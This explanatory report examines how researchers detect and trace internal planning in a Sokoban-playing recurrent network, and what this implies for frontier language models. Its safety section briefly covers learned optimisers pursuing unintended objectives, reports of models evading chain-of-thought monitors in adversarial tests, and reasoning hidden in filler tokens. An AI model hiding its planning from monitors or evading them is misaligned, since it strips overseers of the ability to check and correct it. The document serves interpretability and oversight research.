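# What small networks trained to plan can tell us about planning in frontier language models

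## What does it mean for a neural network to plan?

Planning means working out a course of action before taking it. Classical artificial intelligence treats this as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Nobody disputes that a conventional chess program plans when it plays through thousands of continuations before moving, because its programmers wrote the search themselves. Neural networks are harder to judge because their procedures are learned in training and stored as millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Over the past few years, researchers have examined the internals of a number of small networks, including one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in some of them have found representations of future moves. There is much less direct evidence about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents.

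### Layers, activations and forward passes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that flow through the layers, called activations, change with the input, so a plan for a particular situation would have to be somewhere among them.

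Most language models are transformers. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a list of numbers and refines that list layer by layer. A component called attention brings in information only from earlier positions in the text. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token reply takes 500 runs, or forward passes, each through the same number of layers.

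A recurrent network reuses its layers over time. The Sokoban network in Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, has three main layers and runs them three times before every move, for nine layers of sequential computation. It also carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished plan instead of starting over. Experimenters can give the network extra rounds of computation, which they call thinking steps, by feeding it the same picture several times without letting it act.

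An ordinary transformer cannot run extra rounds of computation within a single token. It gets more computation by producing more tokens, as when it writes out its reasoning before its answer in a chain of thought. The contrast may not last. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a "looped transformer" design that allows more reasoning without written text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

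A network's training matters as much as its architecture. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights and trained only on Sokoban, using 900,000 levels. It lost a tenth of a point for each step and gained one point for each box it pushed onto a target and ten for finishing a level. This training rewards foresight. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and a network that handles only the nearest box will keep failing.

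A language model instead begins with broad pretraining, learning to predict the next token across an enormous range of text. Foresight helps with some of that text and makes no difference to much of the rest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suspect that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their errors. They add that pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan because the training text always supplies the correct preceding words, so a model that fails to prepare for a later word still predicts that word from the correct context. Reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan. This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to be careful about assuming that results from a network that had to plan to succeed also hold for language models.

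In this report, a small planner is a small network that has one narrow task and in which researchers have found internal planning or path-finding. A frontier model is one of the most capable broadly trained language models of its time.

### Four findings that share a name

Someone who says that a network "plans" when it solves difficult mazes might mean only that it behaves as a planner would, such as by avoiding tempting dead ends or doing better with more time to compute. Behaviour of this kind first drew attention to the Sokoban network. But Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that complex learned heuristics (rules of thumb that happen to suit the puzzle) could produce the same behaviour without any internal plan.

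In a maze-solving network, a plan is decodable if a researcher can tell from the activations at the start of the maze which way the network will turn at a junction it hasn't reached yet. This doesn't show that the network uses the information. If altering those activations makes the network turn the other way at the junction, the plan causes behaviour.

A network searches if it generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and chooses among them. A network can have a plan without searching. A commuter who takes the same route every day has the whole route in mind without comparing it with others. Similarly, a network could produce one plan directly, or revise a single plan until it works.

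### Probes, ablation and patching

To find out what information activations contain, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that sorts texts by sentiment. The experimenter leaves that network unchanged, records its activations on many sentences, and trains the probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about parts of speech. In a study of planning, the probe predicts a future move or word.

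A probe's success shows only that the information is present in the network. As Belinkov notes, the probe is trained separately from the network, and its score does not take the network's own task into account. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that this score can be misleading. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. With a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses, the probe scored 82.9 per cent. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. In networks that started with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, still above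 chance.

Probing for plans can also mislead because a model's future output may be predictable even if the model doesn't plan. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activations at 6, a probe could probably predict that 14 will appear four numbers later. The activations only need to encode 6, because the probe can learn the rule itself and work out 14. The model, however, only has to add two each time. It can write 8 without representing 14 anywhere, and 14 has no influence on the numbers that lead up to it.

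The remedy is causal intervention, or changing something inside the network to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The crudest form is ablation, which usually means setting chosen activations to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Setting that neuron to zero makes the completion fail, while setting a neuron outside the circuit to zero has no effect.

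In real networks, an activation usually carries several kinds of information at once, so zeroing it may cause damage unrelated to planning. Zeroing can also make an important component look dispensable, because some networks have backup components that become active when the main one is missing.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with ones from a different run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum sentence with that activation pasted in at the same layer and position. If the model now answers "Paris", the pasted activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Whatever the sentences share, such as the language and the fact that they concern a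 location, stays the same.

Patching activations from an intact prompt into an altered one can show that they are sufficient for a behavior, but not that they are necessary. To test necessity, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the reverse direction, from the altered prompt into the intact one, to see what breaks. They warn that the two tests can give different results, and that neither supports conclusions about prompts unlike those in the experiment.

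In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found a gap between decoding and use in language models. They call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the future word from it especially well, and "causally active" if patching it redirects the output. When they tested models on rhyming couplets in May 2026, only one passed the causal test at the line break, although probes could decode the coming rhyme there in several others.

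### Three working definitions

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had usually also required an explicit world model, a component that represents the environment and predicts how it will respond to an action. The Sokoban network was not designed with such a component, so Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement. Under their definition, the agent must still predict consequences but can use any method to do so.

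Taufeeque and colleagues separate the plan from the process that makes it. Their plan is simply the sequence of actions *a* that the network will take from now on. Write *z*ₜ for the network's activations now and *s*ₖ for a possible state of the puzzle at a later time *k*. The network causally represents its plan if a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions:

- Prediction: *a*ₖ ≈ *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ), on average over later times *k*. The probe can tell from present activations what the network will do when it reaches that state.
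- Causality: after someone edits *z*ₜ, the relation still holds. Changing what the probe decodes changes the later action to match.

Search has its own definition, with several partial or complete plans, an evaluation of their predicted outcomes, and selection of the best.

Language models have no board or boxes, and their actions are words, so Hanna and Ameisen define planning in terms of a model's representation of a later word or concept. In latent planning, which happens in a model's activations and not in text it writes, this representation must do two things. It must cause the model to write that word at some point beyond the very next token, which they call forward planning, and it must cause the model to write a context that makes room for the word, which they call backward planning. (This differs from backward chaining, which finds a path by starting at the goal and stepping back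 towards the start.) For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that already represents "accountant" should write "an" and not "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form as early as the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning, which they don't count as latent planning.

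| Definition | What must be present | What may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, Bush and colleagues | Plans, predictions of their consequences, and an effect on action | An explicit world model |
| Causally represented plan, Taufeeque and colleagues | Future actions that a simple probe can decode and an edit can change | Any evaluation or rival plan |
| Search, Taufeeque and colleagues | Several candidate plans, evaluation, selection | Complete plans or an exact model of the world |
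| Latent planning, Hanna and Ameisen | A represented later word that causes that word and shapes the words before it | Any evaluation or rival plan |

All of these definitions require more than decoding, but they pick out different things. A network that holds one plan and follows it without ever assessing it has a causally represented plan, but it does not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense. A language model that writes "an" because of the upcoming word "accountant" meets the definition of latent planning with a horizon of two words. So "the Sokoban network plans" and "language models plan" can both be true while having rather little in common. Even for Sokoban networks of the same design, Bush and colleagues see something close to search, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that there is no explicit search.

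### Why it matters for safety

The distinction between holding a plan and searching for one matters for AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, and its internal objective may then differ from the one its developers trained it on. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head skilfully for the red objects.

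A network that only holds a plan is not an optimiser in this sense. It is less clear whether this is reassuring, since Hubinger and colleagues say they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue a coherent objective.

Davies and Bearman count the monitoring of written reasoning among the most effective oversight tools for current systems, but latent planning would not appear in the text being monitored. This monitoring is already becoming less effective. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so, although Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can use filler tokens, meaningless fixed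 text that gives them more computation before they answer. This unwritten computation could be planning, but it could just as well be arithmetic, and we could only tell by looking inside the model.

Small networks are far easier to look inside than frontier models. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the Sokoban network's planning to particular activations and weights. Nobody has traced planning in a frontier model in that much detail. Such a small network can serve as a model organism, which researchers study closely because they expect what they learn to apply to others. Which claims about planning in frontier models do these small planners support, and which can only be settled by measuring the frontier models themselves?

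## Does the Sokoban network plan, or only act as if it did?

### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a small warehouse seen from above. In the version most of this research uses, the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid partly filled with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. Because the player cannot pull, a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box at the mouth of a corridor can block everything beyond it. A push can therefore make the level impossible to solve without any sign of this on the screen.

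Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on Sokoban to see whether planning could arise without anyone building it in. Their Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) has no part that copies a known planning method, unlike several earlier game-playing networks, which had parts such as a tree of possible futures or a learned simulator of the game. The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and each of its three layers keeps a few dozen numbers for every square. At each update, a layer recomputes a square's numbers from that square, its eight neighbours, the picture of the level and a rough summary of the whole board. The name DRC(3,3) refers to the three layers and the three times they run per move.

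The training is model-free, meaning that no part of the network is specifically trained to predict what the board will look like next. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward, and training makes a move more likely when it leads to more reward than estimated. The 2019 paper lists about two million weights for DRC(3,3), but the copy retrained by Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million. They checked with the original team and learned that some of the published counts were misprints.

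Guez and colleagues defined planning by what an agent does. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a conventional planner almost perfectly, merely because it contains no explicit look-ahead. So they looked for three behaviours they expected of a planner: coping with unfamiliar levels, learning from fairly little data and doing better with more time. After a billion training steps, their DRC(3,3) network solved 99 per cent of unseen levels, against 84 per cent for a network with a learned simulator. When they cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000, DRC(3,3) did only 6.5 points worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version, DRC(1,1). Adding three boxes to the usual four lowered DRC(3,3)'s score by just 3.5 points.

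These results are consistent with planning, but scores alone are weak evidence for it. A ResNet, an ordinary deep image-processing network with no memory from one move to the next, solved 96 per cent of the same levels.

### What the network does with extra time

The effect of extra time later attracted the most attention. Guez and colleagues made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success rate by about 5 per cent on medium-difficulty levels, which they had selected because a weaker network failed each one ten times. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory has no grid layout, did not improve.

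Later papers give other numbers of steps because each team measured its own network. In the copy that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps. In one example, the network without thinking steps immediately pushes a box aside, then blocks a third box from its target while moving a second. With six thinking steps, it moves the boxes in an order that works. But on one level from an outside collection, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed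 with 32 or more.

Without a forced pause, the network sometimes "paces", walking in a small loop without touching a box. Every step carries a penalty, so training should have removed this habit if it were useless. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps of a level. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75 per cent of the early cycles. The team also stopped the network just before cycles began and made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then repeated the moves it had originally made after the cycle for 30 steps or more.

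For a further test they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more the network stood still instead of pacing, while the total number of idle steps per level stayed roughly constant. They conclude that most pacing is deliberate, though some cycles may be accidents. The word "deliberate" needs care, because the network probably doesn't represent the fact that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle scored only 31 out of 100, where always answering "yes" would score 12.8. The experiments do show that pacing allows useful computation, so training would tend to preserve it.

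Rules of thumb could still explain all of this. Information in the DRC spreads mostly between neighbouring squares, so a pause might just give the network time to process the whole board before a learned rule picks a move.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would also store its plans square by square. They gave every square two labels. One is the direction in which the player will next push a box off that square, and the other is the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either label is "never" if the move doesn't happen in the rest of the game. The correct labels depend on moves the network hasn't made yet, so a probe that reads them early is predicting the network's future behaviour.

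Their simplest probe sees only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. With 160 parameters, it has little room to work out a route for itself. They scored it by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of predicted arrows that are right) with recall *R* (the share of real arrows that the probe finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Accuracy would overstate the probe's performance, because no box ever crosses most squares and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. In the second layer, the probe's F1 was above 0.91 for each of the four box directions. The same kind of probe, given only the raw contents of the square, scored zero for three of the four. That baseline is weak because a single square contains no information about its surroundings, but even a probe given the raw contents of a three-by-three patch reached only about 0.4.

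The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with more mistakes in the player's path than in the boxes' paths. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. Probes for that list did only modestly better than probes on the raw picture, even when they could read a whole layer's memory, so the plan looks more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

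Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels, which greedy play cannot solve. The probes' F1 scores, out of 100, were 86.4 for box directions and 72.3 for the player's directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

The probes also help explain the effect of extra time. While the network stands still, the decoded plan grows longer and matches its later moves better. Pacing tends to begin when the plan is poor. F1 averaged 51 at the first step of a pacing cycle, compared with 68 at the same points in levels where the network was not pacing. The plan then improved faster during cycles, with F1 rising by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them.

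### Rewriting the arrows

Both teams then changed the arrows to see whether the network's moves would change to match. Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels by hand (25 designs per set, each in eight orientations). In one set, the player can take a short or a long route to the boxes; in the other, a box can take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then finished the level by the long route.

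Editing the third layer worked in 98.8 per cent of cases for the player's path and 80.6 per cent for the box's route, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. The 27.8 per cent average has a standard deviation of 38 points, so merely disturbing the network sometimes sends the player the long way round. The edit succeeded less often for the box, but that result is easier to interpret because random vectors rarely worked. In the examples shown, the edit also changes the decoded plan, which then follows the long route well beyond the one square that was given the new arrow.

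Handmade levels with two obvious options are a gentle test. Taufeeque and colleagues used about 24,000 situations from hard levels and tried to change single pushes. Write *h* for the activations at a square, *p* for the probe's vector for the desired direction, and *α* for the reading they want the probe to give. The edited activations are

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading, *h*·*p*, to at least *α*. If the reading is already that high, *h* stays the same. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero, then counted how often the network's action changed to match.

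| Probe | F1 | Causal effect, average (%) | Causal effect, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The average for boxes is only 49.3 per cent, partly because many of the requested pushes would ruin the level. The network tends not to follow an edit that would send a box against a wall it later has to leave. The best-case figure allows for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock. This lenient measure shows that most boxes can be redirected by at least one edit, but the average better indicates how reliably an arrow controls a push.

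A probe is about equally good at reading the player's direction and which box the network will push next, but changing either reading has little effect. The network must be acting mainly on something else, and the box arrows are the best candidate.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 7.1 per cent for the player's direction is far below the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues achieved with nearly the same label, probably because the experiments differed in two ways. Bush's team edited a whole stretch of path at every step, whereas Taufeeque's team edited one square. Bush's team also used levels where either path would do, while in Taufeeque's levels the plan for the boxes largely dictated where the player had to stand. In a custom level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque's team could also steer the player by editing its directions. They conclude that the network gives priority to box directions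 and uses the player's directions as secondary guidance.

### Could a pile of heuristics do all this?

Suppose the network has learned many local rules, such as "continue an arrow into the next free square" or "turn at a wall". These rules would then produce the arrows, and extra time would let the arrows settle.

The interventions rule out one version of this objection, in which the arrows are a by-product that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. They don't show where the arrows come from. The best evidence on that comes from another experiment by Bush and colleagues, which used 200 levels that contain a trap. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target, the obvious move, seals the corridor. The network solved the great majority of these levels when given thinking steps and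 none without them.

The team then tried to replace the thinking time with an edit. They added an arrow at the mouth of the corridor for the player stepping inside, but nothing about the box. In many cases the network pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, and editing the second layer worked especially well. A rule such as "push a box onto the target next to it" wouldn't produce this behavior. Something in the network checks one part of the plan against another and changes an early push to suit a later step. In a similar set of levels, longer corridors also required more thinking time. To solve at least half the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long.

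Other tests are suggestive but not conclusive, because they are illustrations in levels built for the purpose, without success rates over a large sample. In one example, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would cut the player off from another box. Over the next few updates, a longer, workable route replaces it. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan used the shortcut in three of their five examples. In levels with no player, the network still drew routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign of a general procedure for finding such routes. It could also support the sceptic, since a procedure that runs with no player to carry out the plan looks rather like a reflex.

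The network's training history supports the same conclusion as the interventions. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the network could solve when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and the network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking steps only once the probes could read its arrows well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit in their copy of the network appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so the shared timing would be weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger when combined with the finding that plans improve during the thinking steps.

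The network also fails in ways that a textbook search program with enough time would not. To test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a simple read-out based on probes. The rest of the network, with its weights unchanged, then solved 64 of 484 levels bigger than its training levels in both dimensions. Memorised positions can hardly explain that. Yet on a zig-zag corridor, where the route is long but obvious, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. In another Sokoban level, the original network tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

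The network can use heuristics and still plan. Heuristics may well build the arrows, and Taufeeque and colleagues think their evidence is compatible with a network that uses heuristics to refine its plan. By their definition, this is still a causally represented plan. The evidence for such a plan is strong, since two teams found it in separately trained networks and it holds up on hard levels. Bush and colleagues' stricter definition also requires the network to evaluate its plans by their consequences. The corridor experiment is evidence that it does, but only in handmade levels. Researchers also disagree about whether the network compares complete rival plans, and settling that will require a closer look at the weights.

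### Other networks and another game

The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the shape of the board and it gets several rounds of computation per move. Both teams also examined networks that lack some of these advantages. Bush and colleagues trained a nine-layer version that runs only once per move, like a fairly ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2 per cent of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve a further 5.3 per cent of medium levels. The probes found clear arrows only in its later layers, and edits there could redirect the network. A version with one layer that runs nine times per move was weaker and gained 0.8 per cent from thinking steps, but the probes also found arrows in it that influenced its moves.

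The smallest network, DRC(1,1), has one layer that runs once. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a box probe on it scored 72.3 and was noticeably worse at predicting distant moves. The network also paces, and extra thinking time removed about 60 per cent of its early cycles. Thinking steps helped it avoid hasty pushes but, unlike in DRC(3,3), did not let it solve levels with longer solutions.

A ResNet keeps nothing from one move to the next, so it has to construct any plan from scratch in a single forward pass, and it can't pace or use thinking steps. In the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a box probe nevertheless scored 84.5 and predicted about 80 per cent of moves 50 steps ahead. Bush and colleagues tested another ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. The box arrows became clearer up to about the tenth block and the player's arrows up to about the sixteenth, which may mean that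 the network works out the boxes' routes before its own path. Edits to the first block were very successful at changing the route, even though the probes read the plan better in later blocks. These results, which the team calls preliminary, suggest that a network does not need recurrence to form a plan.

The evidence from a second game is much weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food in a maze while ghosts give chase. Probes for the path label that had worked in Sokoban found little. After trying several labels, they found that probes could decode which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps, but trying several makes it easier to find one that works. They did not test whether editing this information changes the player's moves. The decoded paths also change more than in Sokoban and often lead to a nearby pill or an edible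 ghost, so the 16-step label may only approximate what the network represents.

Guez and colleagues had already shown that DRC networks do well at other grid puzzles and at some Atari games, though they judged those networks by their scores and learning speed. They left open whether this kind of planning would work in environments of real-world complexity. Six years later, Bush and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

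## What algorithm does the Sokoban network run?

Probes can reveal that a network holds a plan, but researchers have to study the weights to learn how it makes the plan. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*) examines the weights of the copy of DRC(3,3) that paces. The researchers found that the network starts drawing a route at each box and each target, lengthens these pieces square by square until they meet, and erases pieces that run into walls. Where two routes leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

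### A map for each direction

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The values of one such number across all the squares form a map of the board called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. The team inspected all of them by hand. In 20 channels, a high activation on a square means that the player will later push a box off that square in a particular direction. Three of these channels represent up, six down, five left and six right. Another ten represent the player's own steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, eight carry the next move to the output, and 21 are unlabeled because the team couldn't tell what they do.

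To check that the maps represent future moves, the team tried to predict each channel's activations from simple features of the game. For box-movement channels, the predictions had a correlation of 66 per cent with the real activations when the features included the network's later moves, but below 20 per cent when they included only the current layout of the board.

The network has several channels per direction partly because it plans over different time spans. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square. If the player will push one box right across the square and later push another down across it, a short-term "right" channel holds the first push and a long-term "down" channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, the network's representation of the second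 moves to a short-term channel.

Extra channels also make planning faster. Plan information can move only one square each time a layer updates, but because several layers hold copies of the plan, a route can grow by several squares per move. On a 20-by-20 board, routes grew seven to ten squares out from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### How a route grows

The channels influence one another through kernels, which are three-by-three grids of weights. A kernel determines how much one channel's values at a square and its eight neighbours raise or lower another channel's value at that square in the next update. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so it needs to learn only once that a box pushed right moves one square right.

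Taufeeque and colleagues simplify the update of a channel at one square to

*h* ≈ *o* · tanh(*μ* + *i* · *j*)

Here *h* is the new activation and *μ* is a constant. Each of *i*, *j* and *o* is a sum of kernel outputs, squashed so that *i* and *o* lie between −1 and 1 and *j* lies between 0 and 1. When *j* is near zero it blocks the input *i*, and a negative *o* reverses the sign of the result. The constant stands in for a second, longer-lasting memory, which helps the network but matters less than *i*, *j* and *o*. Replacing that memory with its average at the start of every move lowered the network's performance by 21 per cent, while doing the same to *i*, *j* or *o* left it unable to solve any level.

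Kernels that read the picture of the level start each route. For a box, they activate squares ahead of it in the channel's direction. For a target, they activate the squares from which a box could arrive. Linear extension kernels then continue each piece in a straight line, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Transformers trained to find paths in graphs also work backwards from the goal. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, as when a route heading right turns down. They have smaller weights than the linear extension kernels, so a route usually runs straight until something blocks it.

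On their own, these kernels would extend a route past its target or into a wall. Other kernels prevent this by subtracting activation at targets, next to boxes and at walls. If a route does reach a wall, *o* is strongly negative there, and the activation on that square also becomes negative. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so the negative activation travels back along the route and erases it, a process the team calls backtracking.

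When two routes leave the same square in different directions, a winner-takes-all mechanism selects one. At each square, the short-term channels for the four directions reinforce themselves and subtract from one another, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. The long-term channels are not part of this mechanism, so the network can store a later push without disturbing the next one.

The network still has to turn the boxes' routes into moves. Kernels copy each route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player pushes from behind. The player's channels also have extension kernels, which connect the player to the box. Four more channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and another four spread it over the whole board, where the network's final stage reads it. After each move, the new picture of the board causes the kernels to delete the completed step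 from the plan.

### An idealised example

This example uses a patch of board with one box and one target. The player can walk around the outside, and we ignore any route that takes the box off the patch. The activations below are made up to show the mechanism, and the real network's activations are much messier.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | floor |
| B | floor | wall | floor |
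| C | wall | wall | target |

The only route that works goes right along the top row and then down the third column. A push down from A1 would leave the box stuck at B1. In the next table, "A1 right" means the activation of the "right" channel at square A1. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

| Tick | A1 right | A2 right | A3 down | B3 down | A1 down | B1 down | C1 down |
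|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

At tick 1, the kernels that read the picture activate both "right" and "down" at the box, "down" slightly more strongly. They also activate "down" at B3, the last square before the target. At tick 2, the linear kernels extend the box's two pieces to A2 and B1 and the target's piece back to A3. "Down" is now suppressing "right" at the box.

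At tick 3, a turn kernel links A2 to A3, so the piece from the box and the piece from the target join and strengthen each other. The other route has reached the wall at C1, where its activation turns negative. The negative activation spreads back to B1 at tick 4 and to the box at tick 5. "Down" then becomes too weak to suppress "right", which dominates by tick 6.

If the player starts above the box and the network has to act after three ticks, it will push the box down and ruin the level. One thinking step would give it three more ticks, enough to correct the plan.

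### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the network's memory in selected channels. They replaced those channels' activations with the ones the network would have had if it had started from a blank state and seen only the previous picture. This removes anything built up over earlier moves but leaves short-term computation intact.

| Channels that lost their stored state | Drop in solve rate on medium levels (%) |
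|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 |

The fair comparison is between the two groups of 37 channels, where the path channels matter about four times as much. The other channels still have an effect of 10.5 per cent, so they also store something that the network uses.

The team then tested on 10,000 moves whether editing channels directly could make the network take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, and edits to the player's channels 53.2 per cent. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the team did not restrict the test to those moments. An edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions, so the comparable probe results are the best-case ones, 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for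 the player. For boxes, working with individual channels gives only slightly better control than using a probe. The main advantage of individual channels is that they can be connected to the weights that produce them.

Other experiments tested individual steps of the algorithm. In a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right, both routes appeared in the channels at first. The down-first route then displaced the other because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more. Setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero left both routes active.

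The team tested backtracking on a 20-by-20 level where the route growing back from the target reaches a fork. The route first continued straight, then turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back and weakened that branch at the fork, and the other branch grew until it met the route from the box. When the team forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

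They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The team expected a lower figure for short-term channels, where negative values also come from competition between directions and from heuristics that avoid deadlocks. Still, backtracking from obstacles explains only about half of the losses in these channels, which are the closest to action.

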